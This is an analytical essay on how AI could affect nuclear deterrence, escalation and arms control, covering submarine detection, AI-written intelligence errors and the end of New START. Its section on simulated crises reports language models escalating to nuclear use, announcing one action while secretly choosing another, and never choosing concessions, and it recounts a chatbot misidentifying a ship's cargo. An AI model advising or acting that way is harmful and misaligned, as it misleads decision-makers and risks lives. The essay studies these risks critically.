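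These beliefs probably do more to keep the risk low now than any promise or threat does, but they could change quickly, for example after a striking military success with AI. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure. The table gives some reason to expect caution when the alternative is nuclear war, but much less when leaders believe they can delay a rival with a cheap attack that nobody will trace to them.

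## Whether AI could weaken nuclear deterrence or speed up escalation

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if the country that holds them could still retaliate. If AI allowed one side to destroy the other's arsenal before it could be launched, a war that would be suicidal today might become winnable. Even if both sides could still retaliate, AI could raise the risk of escalation by giving leaders false information or less time to check what they are told.

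### What a disarming strike would need

On the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways an attacker could keep a rival from retaliating. It could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences strong enough to stop a counterattack. It could also combine these, using defences to stop the few missiles that survived its strike.

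An attacker knows where missile silos are because they do not move, but it needs an almost direct hit to destroy one. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which move often and can hide under netting or bridges or in tunnels. Submarines are even harder to find. The attacker has to hit everything within minutes, because many nuclear powers plan to launch as soon as their sensors detect an attack. A missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes (Pimpale, 2026, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*).

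Suppose the victim has 1,000 warheads, and the attacker's missile defences stop 90 percent of those that survive the first strike.

| Share destroyed in the first strike | Warheads left | Warheads that get through, on average | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 1 | 35% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker that destroyed 99 percent of its opponent's nuclear arsenal and had far better missile defences than any country has today would still have about a two in three chance of losing at least one city.

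Submarines make a first strike riskier for the attacker, because each can carry as many as 200 warheads. If the victim has five at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one, the chance that at least one escapes is 23 percent. At 99 percent, it is still 5 percent. These figures assume that the submarines escape or sink independently. If a single flaw in the attacker's search method could hide all five, the strike would be less likely to fail, but a failure would be far more destructive.

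### Whether AI could find the submarines

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mainly find submarines by listening for them. Designers have made submarines very quiet, and commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. Surface ships are much easier to follow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that a Chinese company, Jing'an, claimed to have located more than 100 American warships within days by comparing ship and flight data. American officials doubted that such companies could penetrate the military's stealth communications.

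AI might find submarines by combining many faint signals. Sonar can pick up sound, magnetic sensors can detect a steel hull, and satellite radar can sometimes show the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale would add satellite lasers, which could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them once found.

He argues that such a search has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford to hunt submarines and stop missiles on a scale its rival could not match.

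Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28–48 percent of spending and administration another 21–22 percent. Much of this is office work that AI might do. But even if AI made all research, development and administration free, production would still cost 31–51 percent of current spending, so total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects large savings there too, because the price of many components mostly reflects design and testing, but production also includes welding, assembly and materials.

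His missile defence example needs an even larger saving. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the attacker can add a missile for a tenth of what the defender spends to stop it. Pimpale imagines AI cutting the price of an interceptor to $100,000, a hundredfold saving. The tenfold saving he forecasts would only bring interceptors down to the price of missiles, and the attacker could then regain its advantage with cheap decoys.

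### Whether countermeasures would hold

Winter-Levy expects a state whose submarines are being hunted to respond, and says it could jam sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater to create false targets. Russia and China could also use underwater sensors to protect their submarines, which generally stay closer to home than American ones. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least the next 20 years.

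In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a government could never be confident that a disarming strike would work. Thousands of sensors, missiles and computers would have to perform correctly the first time, and nobody can rehearse an attack on an enemy's real forces. He draws on Edward Geist, who thinks that interpreting all the sensor data may be impossible for any computer, and that the targeted country could make the problem as hard as it liked by adding decoys. A cyberattack on launch communications would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Governments could also make a cyberattack harder by isolating launch systems more strictly from outside networks.

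A state that feared its rival's defences could also deliver nuclear bombs without missiles, by using underwater drones or by smuggling small bombs into the rival's cities before a war. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part as a response to American missile defences.

The weaker state could take many of these measures without advanced AI, which is a good answer to Pimpale's claim that it could not afford to keep up. But some are alarming, because unauthorized people could get hold of hidden bombs, and missiles programmed to fly without further contact could not be recalled after a mistake. Fearon accepts that restoring the threat of retaliation could create new dangers, so deterrence might survive in a form that made accidental nuclear war more likely.

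The main uncertainty is how fast AI will advance. Lalwani says that very rapid progress could change the pair's conclusion, because a rival might have no time to respond. The United States has held a temporary advantage before, when its navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to reach the open ocean. But the United States would still have needed to destroy the rest of the Soviet arsenal at the same time.

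Warnings that deterrence is about to fail also predate today's AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that two leading scholars said in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later. No government has yet acted on the advantage this would create. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The calculations above give a president good reason to doubt the claim even if the system were almost always right.

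### Fear of a strike that may never be possible

A government might still worry that its rival's president would say yes. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller and Brundage both warn that leaders could attack because they believe a rival is about to neutralize their nuclear weapons, even if the rival could never do so.

Short of war, Pimpale expects worried governments to build more warheads, allow less time for decisions, interfere with each other's satellites, and rely more on launching at the first warning. Leaders who know their submarines will survive can wait to see whether an alarm is real. But if they think AI has made the submarines visible, they risk losing their whole deterrent by waiting, and may have to decide within minutes from sensor data alone.

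China and the United States already have grounds to suspect each other. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of procurement requests that China's military published in 2023 and 2024, and describes its pursuit of AI for command, surveillance and targeting. The United States wants AI to help run Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that American agencies had also used AI to test whether a hostile AI could break into military networks or crack nuclear codes, though little of that work accounted for models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

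How governments respond may matter more than whether their fears are accurate. Better-hidden submarines and more secure communications give a country's leaders time to wait without threatening the rival's weapons. Launching on warning protects the same arsenal but raises the risk of starting a war by mistake.

### Language models in simulated crises

Washington and Beijing say that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a human can make that decision on a machine's advice. Researchers have therefore tested how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave in a crisis. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and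 very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Both studies tested models that are now obsolete.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer and more demanding simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely modelled on those of the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

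At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. The table shows how often each model went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is out of 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so Gemini's 7 percent is a single case. That was the only time a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model chose a less extreme action, which a simulated accident then escalated.

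The most worrying result is that the models never chose any of the eight options for accommodation, which ranged from a minor concession to surrender, even when they were losing, though they sometimes reduced the violence. Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats or uses.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all of its appearances in games with one. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, just before the deadline. A safety test without time pressure could have missed this behaviour. However, the deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed.

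Payne also concludes that conflict sped up when both sides found each other's signals credible, but the evidence for this is weak. When Claude played itself, credibility was high and the game went nuclear on turn 4. GPT-5.2's signals were just as credible when it played itself, but that game didn't go nuclear until turn 6 and went on for 40 turns. Gemini's signals were the least credible, yet its game against itself went nuclear on turn 1.

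The simulation provides limited evidence about how governments would behave. The models were playing a game with a winner, some scenarios presented an opportunity as one that would not come again, and nobody died when the models chose badly. Real leaders have advisers, generals who may object, and families in the target area. They also make concessions, as in 1962, when Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Payne himself warns that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers check them against how people reason.

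The results are better evidence about the advice a government might get. An adviser that never suggests a concession could be dangerous even if a human makes every decision, particularly when that human is short of time. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people relied on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Governments may also be tempted to give up control deliberately. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because humans are less able to back out.

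### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an AI error reportedly brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the article, the military had widely shared a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

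According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which summarizes CNN's reporting, the intelligence report came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst gave a chatbot secret intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Officials looked into the source of the claim only just before the operation was due to begin.

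Four people told CNN that the military had planned to intercept the ship. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), two of them described armed personnel preparing to board and two said that aircraft were already in the air. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to its questions. Other outlets, including The Indian Express and The New Republic (*U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*), repeat CNN's account without confirming it independently, so the story still depends on CNN's anonymous sources.

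The claim that the report "almost started a war" is less well supported than the claim that an operation was under way. It is one source's judgment, and a boarding would have led to war only if China had responded with force and neither government had then backed down. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of argument, an inspection found none, and the dispute ended without fighting. American intelligence made that mistake without AI, but both governments had time to resolve it.

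The report's format probably made the 2026 error more dangerous. Officers trust a standard intelligence report because they assume an analyst has checked it, but AI can now produce one that nobody has checked. One of CNN's sources said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Others said the rush to adopt AI was pressuring analysts to work faster, and that no single set of rules governed how AI was used.

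### AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

The pressure for speed comes from the leadership of the US Defense Department. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan to give AI tools to the department's three million military and civilian personnel, and later said American forces were using "every tool of AI" against Iran. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that by May eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to provide AI for the department's classified networks, partly to help with combat decisions.

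It is harder to find out what these tools do in battle. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment complains that the public debate lacks basic facts about which systems militaries use and whether they work. We therefore cannot tell whether AI has made either war more likely to spread. The ship episode is the clearest reported case in which AI might have done so, and that case involved an analyst's chatbot rather than an autonomous weapon.

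In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields that housed nuclear-capable bombers, using drones it had smuggled deep into the country. Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack, perhaps because its submarines and land-based missiles were unharmed. AI that lets drones find targets without a pilot could make such raids easier to repeat on a larger scale. A nuclear power might then lose part of its deterrent in a conventional war and be unsure whether its enemy was preparing to destroy the rest.

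### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

The First World War grew out of a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and the Korean War began between two small states before American and Chinese troops fought each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that research on AI and war has focused too much on direct confrontation between great powers and neglected smaller conflicts that draw them in.

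Their first model multiplies four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers become involved on opposing sides, how often that involvement escalates, and how often efforts to calm the situation fail. They call the result a probability, but it is easier to understand as the expected number of great-power wars in a given period, since the first factor is a rate.

The paper gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how the factors combine. Suppose 20 smaller wars begin in a decade, great powers back opposing sides in 10 percent of them, 10 percent of those cases escalate, and diplomacy then succeeds 95 percent of the time. The expected number of great-power wars is 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.01 per decade. If AI raised the rates of opposing involvement and escalation to 15 percent each and reduced diplomatic success to 90 percent, the expected number would be 0.045,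 or 4.5 times as high. The drop in diplomatic success alone would double the risk, because diplomacy would fail 10 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

Kempkey and colleagues think diplomacy kept Cold War proxy wars from spreading partly because leaders had hours to decide and could deny responsibility for what their allies did. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions could reduce both advantages. They also say that no Cold War proxy war escalated in this way, which is true only if China was not yet a great power when it fought the United States in Korea.

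A second model estimates the combined effect of many smaller wars on the risk of great-power war. It multiplies the instability they cause by the usual rate of great-power crises and by the share of those crises that become wars. Smaller wars could raise the risk by spreading disinformation, leading states to change patrons, or giving great powers a place to test AI weapons and a reason to build more. Fake videos and other synthetic media could also make it harder for governments to trust what they see and hear from each other during a crisis.

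Kempkey and colleagues count the South China Sea, Sudan and the rivalry between India and Pakistan among the most dangerous cases today. They say India and Pakistan have great-power patrons on opposing sides for the first time. But in the 1971 war the Soviet Union supported India while the United States and China favoured Pakistan, and the fighting did not spread to the patrons.

The models are useful mainly for showing where to intervene. Kempkey and colleagues judge whether AI is likely to raise or lower each factor, but not by how much. They leave out interactions between the pathways and do not estimate the risk of a direct great-power war for comparison. Their argument depends on capable AI spreading to smaller states and armed groups, but they do not predict when that will happen. They acknowledge that AI could also help governments manage crises.

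### Whether better information could prevent mistaken wars

If some wars start because governments misjudge each other's strength, better intelligence should prevent some of them. Kreps suggests that advanced AI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between rivals. It could show that an apparent mobilization matches last year's exercise, translate an ambiguous statement more accurately, or check an alarm against data from other sensors before anyone alerts the president.

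In Payne's simulation, AI models had mixed success at predicting their opponents' moves. In games without deadlines, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. But the models' predictions often failed at the decisive moment. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 might be using empty threats to hide preparations for a real attack, but predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop at a threat, and lost to a nuclear strike on that turn.

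Knowing an enemy's plans also does not always prevent war. In early 2022 the United States publicized intelligence that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but Russia invaded anyway. Satellites and AI are better at counting tanks than at estimating how long a government will fight, and Putin seems to have misjudged mainly how long Ukraine's government would.

Reducing errors would be most valuable in early warning of a nuclear attack, but better technology could have a perverse effect there. Suppose a system falsely reports an attack once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years, and the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. An alarm then has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to about 9 percent, so roughly ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

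If AI cut a warning system's false alarms to a tenth, leaders would have more reason to believe each alarm. The risk of accidental nuclear war would rise if they became more than ten times as likely to launch in response to a false one. The improvement would be much safer in a country whose weapons could survive an attack, because its leaders could wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

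## When rival states have agreed to limit their weapons

A government can hide its submarines or harden its silos on its own, but it needs its rival's agreement to limit the weapons that threaten them. Rivals have seldom reached such agreements. The case for seeking one depends partly on whether building up weapons makes war more likely.

### Whether arms races lead to war

A state that arms to protect itself often makes its neighbours less safe, because they cannot be sure what the weapons are for. If they arm in response, the first state may end up no safer than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Missile defences are an example, since they could also shield a country that struck first from retaliation. The dilemma is milder when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, or when defending is much easier than attacking.

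*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) argues that states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, whereas many scholars have argued that states become worse off as attacking gets easier. When attackers have a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. With a moderate advantage, states need large and expensive forces to deter attacks, and the wars that still happen are longer and more destructive.

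The security dilemma suggests that arms races lead to war, while deterrence theory suggests that they prevent it. Wallace (1979) tested this in *Arms Races and Escalation*, using 99 serious disputes between great powers. For each dispute, he multiplied the two countries' rates of military growth beforehand and treated a high result as an arms race. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race (82 percent) and only 3 of the 71 without one (4 percent).

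Critics found two serious problems. Multiplying growth rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race. Two countries that are each building up their arms by 10 percent a year score 100, but so does a pair in which one rate is 50 percent and the other is 2. Wallace also split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate case, although the pairs were hardly independent. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the result with his own measure and found that war followed 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race (23 percent) and 9 of 73 without one (12 percent). If arms races made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 30 percent of the time.

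But with only 13 arms races, Diehl could easily have missed a real effect. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) compared several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes, and found a significant link between arms races and escalation in all of them. Removing the most controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one test, which used Diehl's measure on 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes with an arms race escalated to war (26 percent), compared with 17 of the 204 without one (8 percent).

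If the 53 disputes that involved arms races had escalated at the same rate as the others, they would have produced about four wars instead of 14. Ending arms races could therefore have prevented at most about ten of the 31 wars, and fewer if the arms races did not cause the whole difference.

All these studies looked only at disputes that had occurred, so they could not detect arms races that prevented disputes from arising. Suppose there are two equally large groups of rivals, and only one group is racing. The rivals who are not racing have 20 disputes, two of which become wars, while those who are racing have five disputes, one of which becomes a war. Disputes between the racing rivals are twice as likely to escalate, yet those rivals fight half as many wars.

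In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) identified arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars, so the study found no sign that racing deterred them. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro find that military spending does deter, but that even sharp increases bring only modest gains.

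It is harder to show that the arms races caused the wars, because governments buy weapons when they expect to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by asking whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues used a statistical model meant to allow for existing hostility, but hostility is difficult to measure. Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, points out that motives distinguish an arms race from two simultaneous build-ups, and that researchers struggle to capture those motives. The evidence is good enough to treat an arms race as a warning sign and to doubt that racing keeps the peace, but not to estimate how many wars a treaty would prevent.

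### Why agreements are rare

Arms races would be expensive even if they caused no wars. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) reports that the world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals that cut their forces by the same proportion could save money while keeping roughly the same balance of power.

A state can prove that it is not cheating on an arms agreement by letting inspectors in, but states often refuse. Coe and Vaynman argue that they refuse because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable or how little ammunition it holds. An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side learns enough to do better by attacking or building up its own forces.

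A simplified version of their model shows when both conditions can hold. Suppose a secret weapons programme would cost a state 2 this year and have a 20 percent chance of success. Success would be worth 50 more than losing the deal, and staying in the deal is worth 20 more than losing it. The programme's expected gain is 0.2 × 50 − 2, or 8. But the deal ends, and the state loses the 20, if the programme succeeds and so reveals the new weapons, or if inspectors find it first. If inspectors have a chance *d* of finding a programme that has not yet succeeded, the expected loss is 20 × (0.2 + 0.8*d*). That reaches 8 when *d* is 25 percent, so monitoring weaker than this would not deter cheating.

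If the programme had a 40 percent chance of success instead, the inspectors would need an 83 percent chance of finding it. Suppose any inspections good enough to catch more than half of all cheating would reveal so much that the inspecting side would prefer to attack. The two sides could then agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one.

Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996, but his government kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either would have shown the United States, which was trying to get him overthrown, how he was protected. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that he was still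 hiding weapons work.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) extends the argument to technology. If a weapon closely resembles a civilian product, inspectors have to look harder to find it. If armies and businesses use the technology widely, inspectors will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement. Limits should therefore be hardest to agree on where both are true, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". They classified 24 military technologies, some of which they split into periods as the technology changed, for a total of 29 cases.

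| Type of technology | Examples | Cases | Cases with any agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian versions, few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970 | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to tell, many uses | Warships, aircraft, artillery | 16 | 16, including 3 with limits imposed only on defeated states |
| Hard to tell, few uses | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to tell, many uses | Cyber weapons, modern drones | 5 | 1 |

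The pattern is clear, but some of it depends on how the cases were classified. Modern biological and chemical technology receive identical scores because the military versions of both are hard to tell from civilian ones, and both have few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet biological technology is placed in the dead zone, and chemical technology in the group where agreements are possible. If chemical weapons were moved to the dead zone, it would contain a treaty with intrusive inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The dead zone also includes motor vehicles, which governments may never have wanted to limit. In addition, a minor restriction in an armistice counts the same as a major treaty between superpowers.

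A comparison from the late 1970s is better evidence. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range missiles and bombers, but their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. Any spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The political relationship was the same in both sets of talks, so it cannot explain the difference. The technology probably explains it, although the two governments may also have cared less about banning anti-satellite weapons.

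### Battleships, missiles and germs

The table sets out the main agreements that test these ideas. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and INF for Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces.

| Agreement | Main limit | Means of checking | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and battlecruisers: 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | Spies, diplomats and the press | Expired at the end of 1936 after Japan withdrew |
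| SALT I, 1972 | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles, and a cap on missile defences | Satellites and other national intelligence | The freeze ran out in 1977; the United States left the treaty on defences in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | None | Still in force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, then national intelligence | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
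| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The naval treaty worked without inspectors because battleships took years to build and nobody could hide one. The British Admiralty accepted that a rival might slightly exceed the tonnage limits unnoticed, but was confident it would hear about any large violation. Between the wars, the great powers also discussed limiting armies and air forces, but failed to agree. Airliner factories could switch to making bombers, so France wanted inspections. Britain refused them, partly because they would have shown that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

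The treaty reduced spending on battleships for over a decade, but competition partly moved to cruisers. It limited only the size of each cruiser, and their total tonnage had no cap until a second treaty in 1930. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934. Its government wanted equality with Britain and the United States, a dispute that monitoring could not have settled.

The superpowers tried to freeze their missile forces in 1964 and failed, but succeeded with SALT I eight years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles had changed more than the satellites. In 1962 American intelligence reported that Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the early 1970s the missiles sat in silos that did not resemble a space centre. Both explanations are plausible, but politics could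 also explain the difference. A freeze in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union far behind the United States, whereas by 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up.

SALT I also had a large loophole. It limited launchers, which satellites could count, but not the warheads they carried. A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could fit each with three warheads and triple its striking power without breaking the agreement. Both sides added warheads throughout the 1970s. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of such negotiations, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the accompanying treaty on missile defences.

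The INF Treaty covered mobile missiles, which satellites could easily miss, so it needed inspectors. The United States first proposed letting them go anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring at one production site in each country. The Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

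This is a good example of engineers reducing the conflict between openness and security. But the Soviets changed their minds mainly because the political leadership decided that its generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. A leader who wants an agreement may judge the same inspection less dangerous than a predecessor did. This makes it difficult to separate Coe and Vaynman's explanation from the simpler one that agreements happen when leaders want them.

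Biological weapons are much harder to monitor, because a laboratory can grow the same microbe for a vaccine or a weapon. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the true cause until 1992.

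States later spent six years negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would expose commercial secrets and its defensive research without catching determined cheats. This objection is close to what Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict. The convention probably reinforced the view that biological weapons are illegitimate, and most members seem to have obeyed it. But many of them had little use for these weapons anyway, and the convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which wanted them.

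### Whether restraint brought peace

The superpowers first agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals in 1972, 27 years into the long peace, so such limits cannot explain how that peace began or how it survived the Cuban missile crisis. The naval treaties did not prevent the Second World War either.

More often, rivals could agree to limits because their relations had improved, and the limits ended because relations worsened. The Washington Naval Treaty came out of a conference that also settled several disputes in the Pacific, and it collapsed after Japan seized Manchuria. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after signing it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty as the Cold War was winding down.

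Rival states can agree to limit their weapons even when relations are poor. In May 1972 President Nixon ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and less than three weeks later he signed SALT I in Moscow. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control as part of a wider effort to prevent war by containing challenges to their joint dominance. On this view, even fierce rivals can agree if they share an interest in keeping their competition from escalating.

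Arms agreements may have made the peace more secure even if they did not create it. Caps on missile defences reduced each side's fear of losing its ability to retaliate, and inspections gave planners actual weapons counts when they would otherwise have assumed the worst. Because the war did not happen, nobody can measure how much the caps and inspections lowered the risk of it.

### The end of New START

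New START took effect on 5 February 2011. Besides limiting deployed weapons, it capped each side's deployed and non-deployed launchers at a combined 800, so that neither could keep a large reserve for a sudden expansion. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, but covers hid the warheads' design. The two sides carried out 328 inspections in all.

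Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. President Putin complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them. His complaint illustrates the conflict between openness and security, though it may also have been a pretext. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) explains that Russia also demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join any future talks.

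Russia stopped sharing data about its forces, and the United States did the same in return. But Russia said it would keep to the limits, and American intelligence mostly agreed that it did. The State Department's report for 2024 said that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have gone slightly over it at times. So the limits roughly held for three years without inspectors. Both countries had planned their new weapons around them, and neither could expand cheaply.

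In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said on 11 February that Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did. Six days later an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said he knew of no informal agreement.

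Little had changed by the autumn. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In October the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that the two countries had no treaty limiting their arsenals, no tacit understanding and no negotiations. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents and misunderstandings remained in force. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that on 19 October Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in China the following month.

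Without limits, the United States and Russia could put more warheads on missiles they already have. The Federation estimates that the United States could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, more realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. These changes would take months or years, but either side could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within weeks. At most, both deployed arsenals could nearly double.

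China is the main obstacle to a new treaty. The United States wants any agreement to cover China's growing arsenal, while China says its forces are far too small for it to take part in such talks. Equal limits would also no longer satisfy everyone. Suppose Russia has 1,550 warheads, China has 600, and the United States insists on matching the two combined, which would require 2,150. If Russia insists on equality with the United States, it would build up to 2,150 as well, and the American target would rise to 2,750. No cap can satisfy both demands unless China has no warheads.

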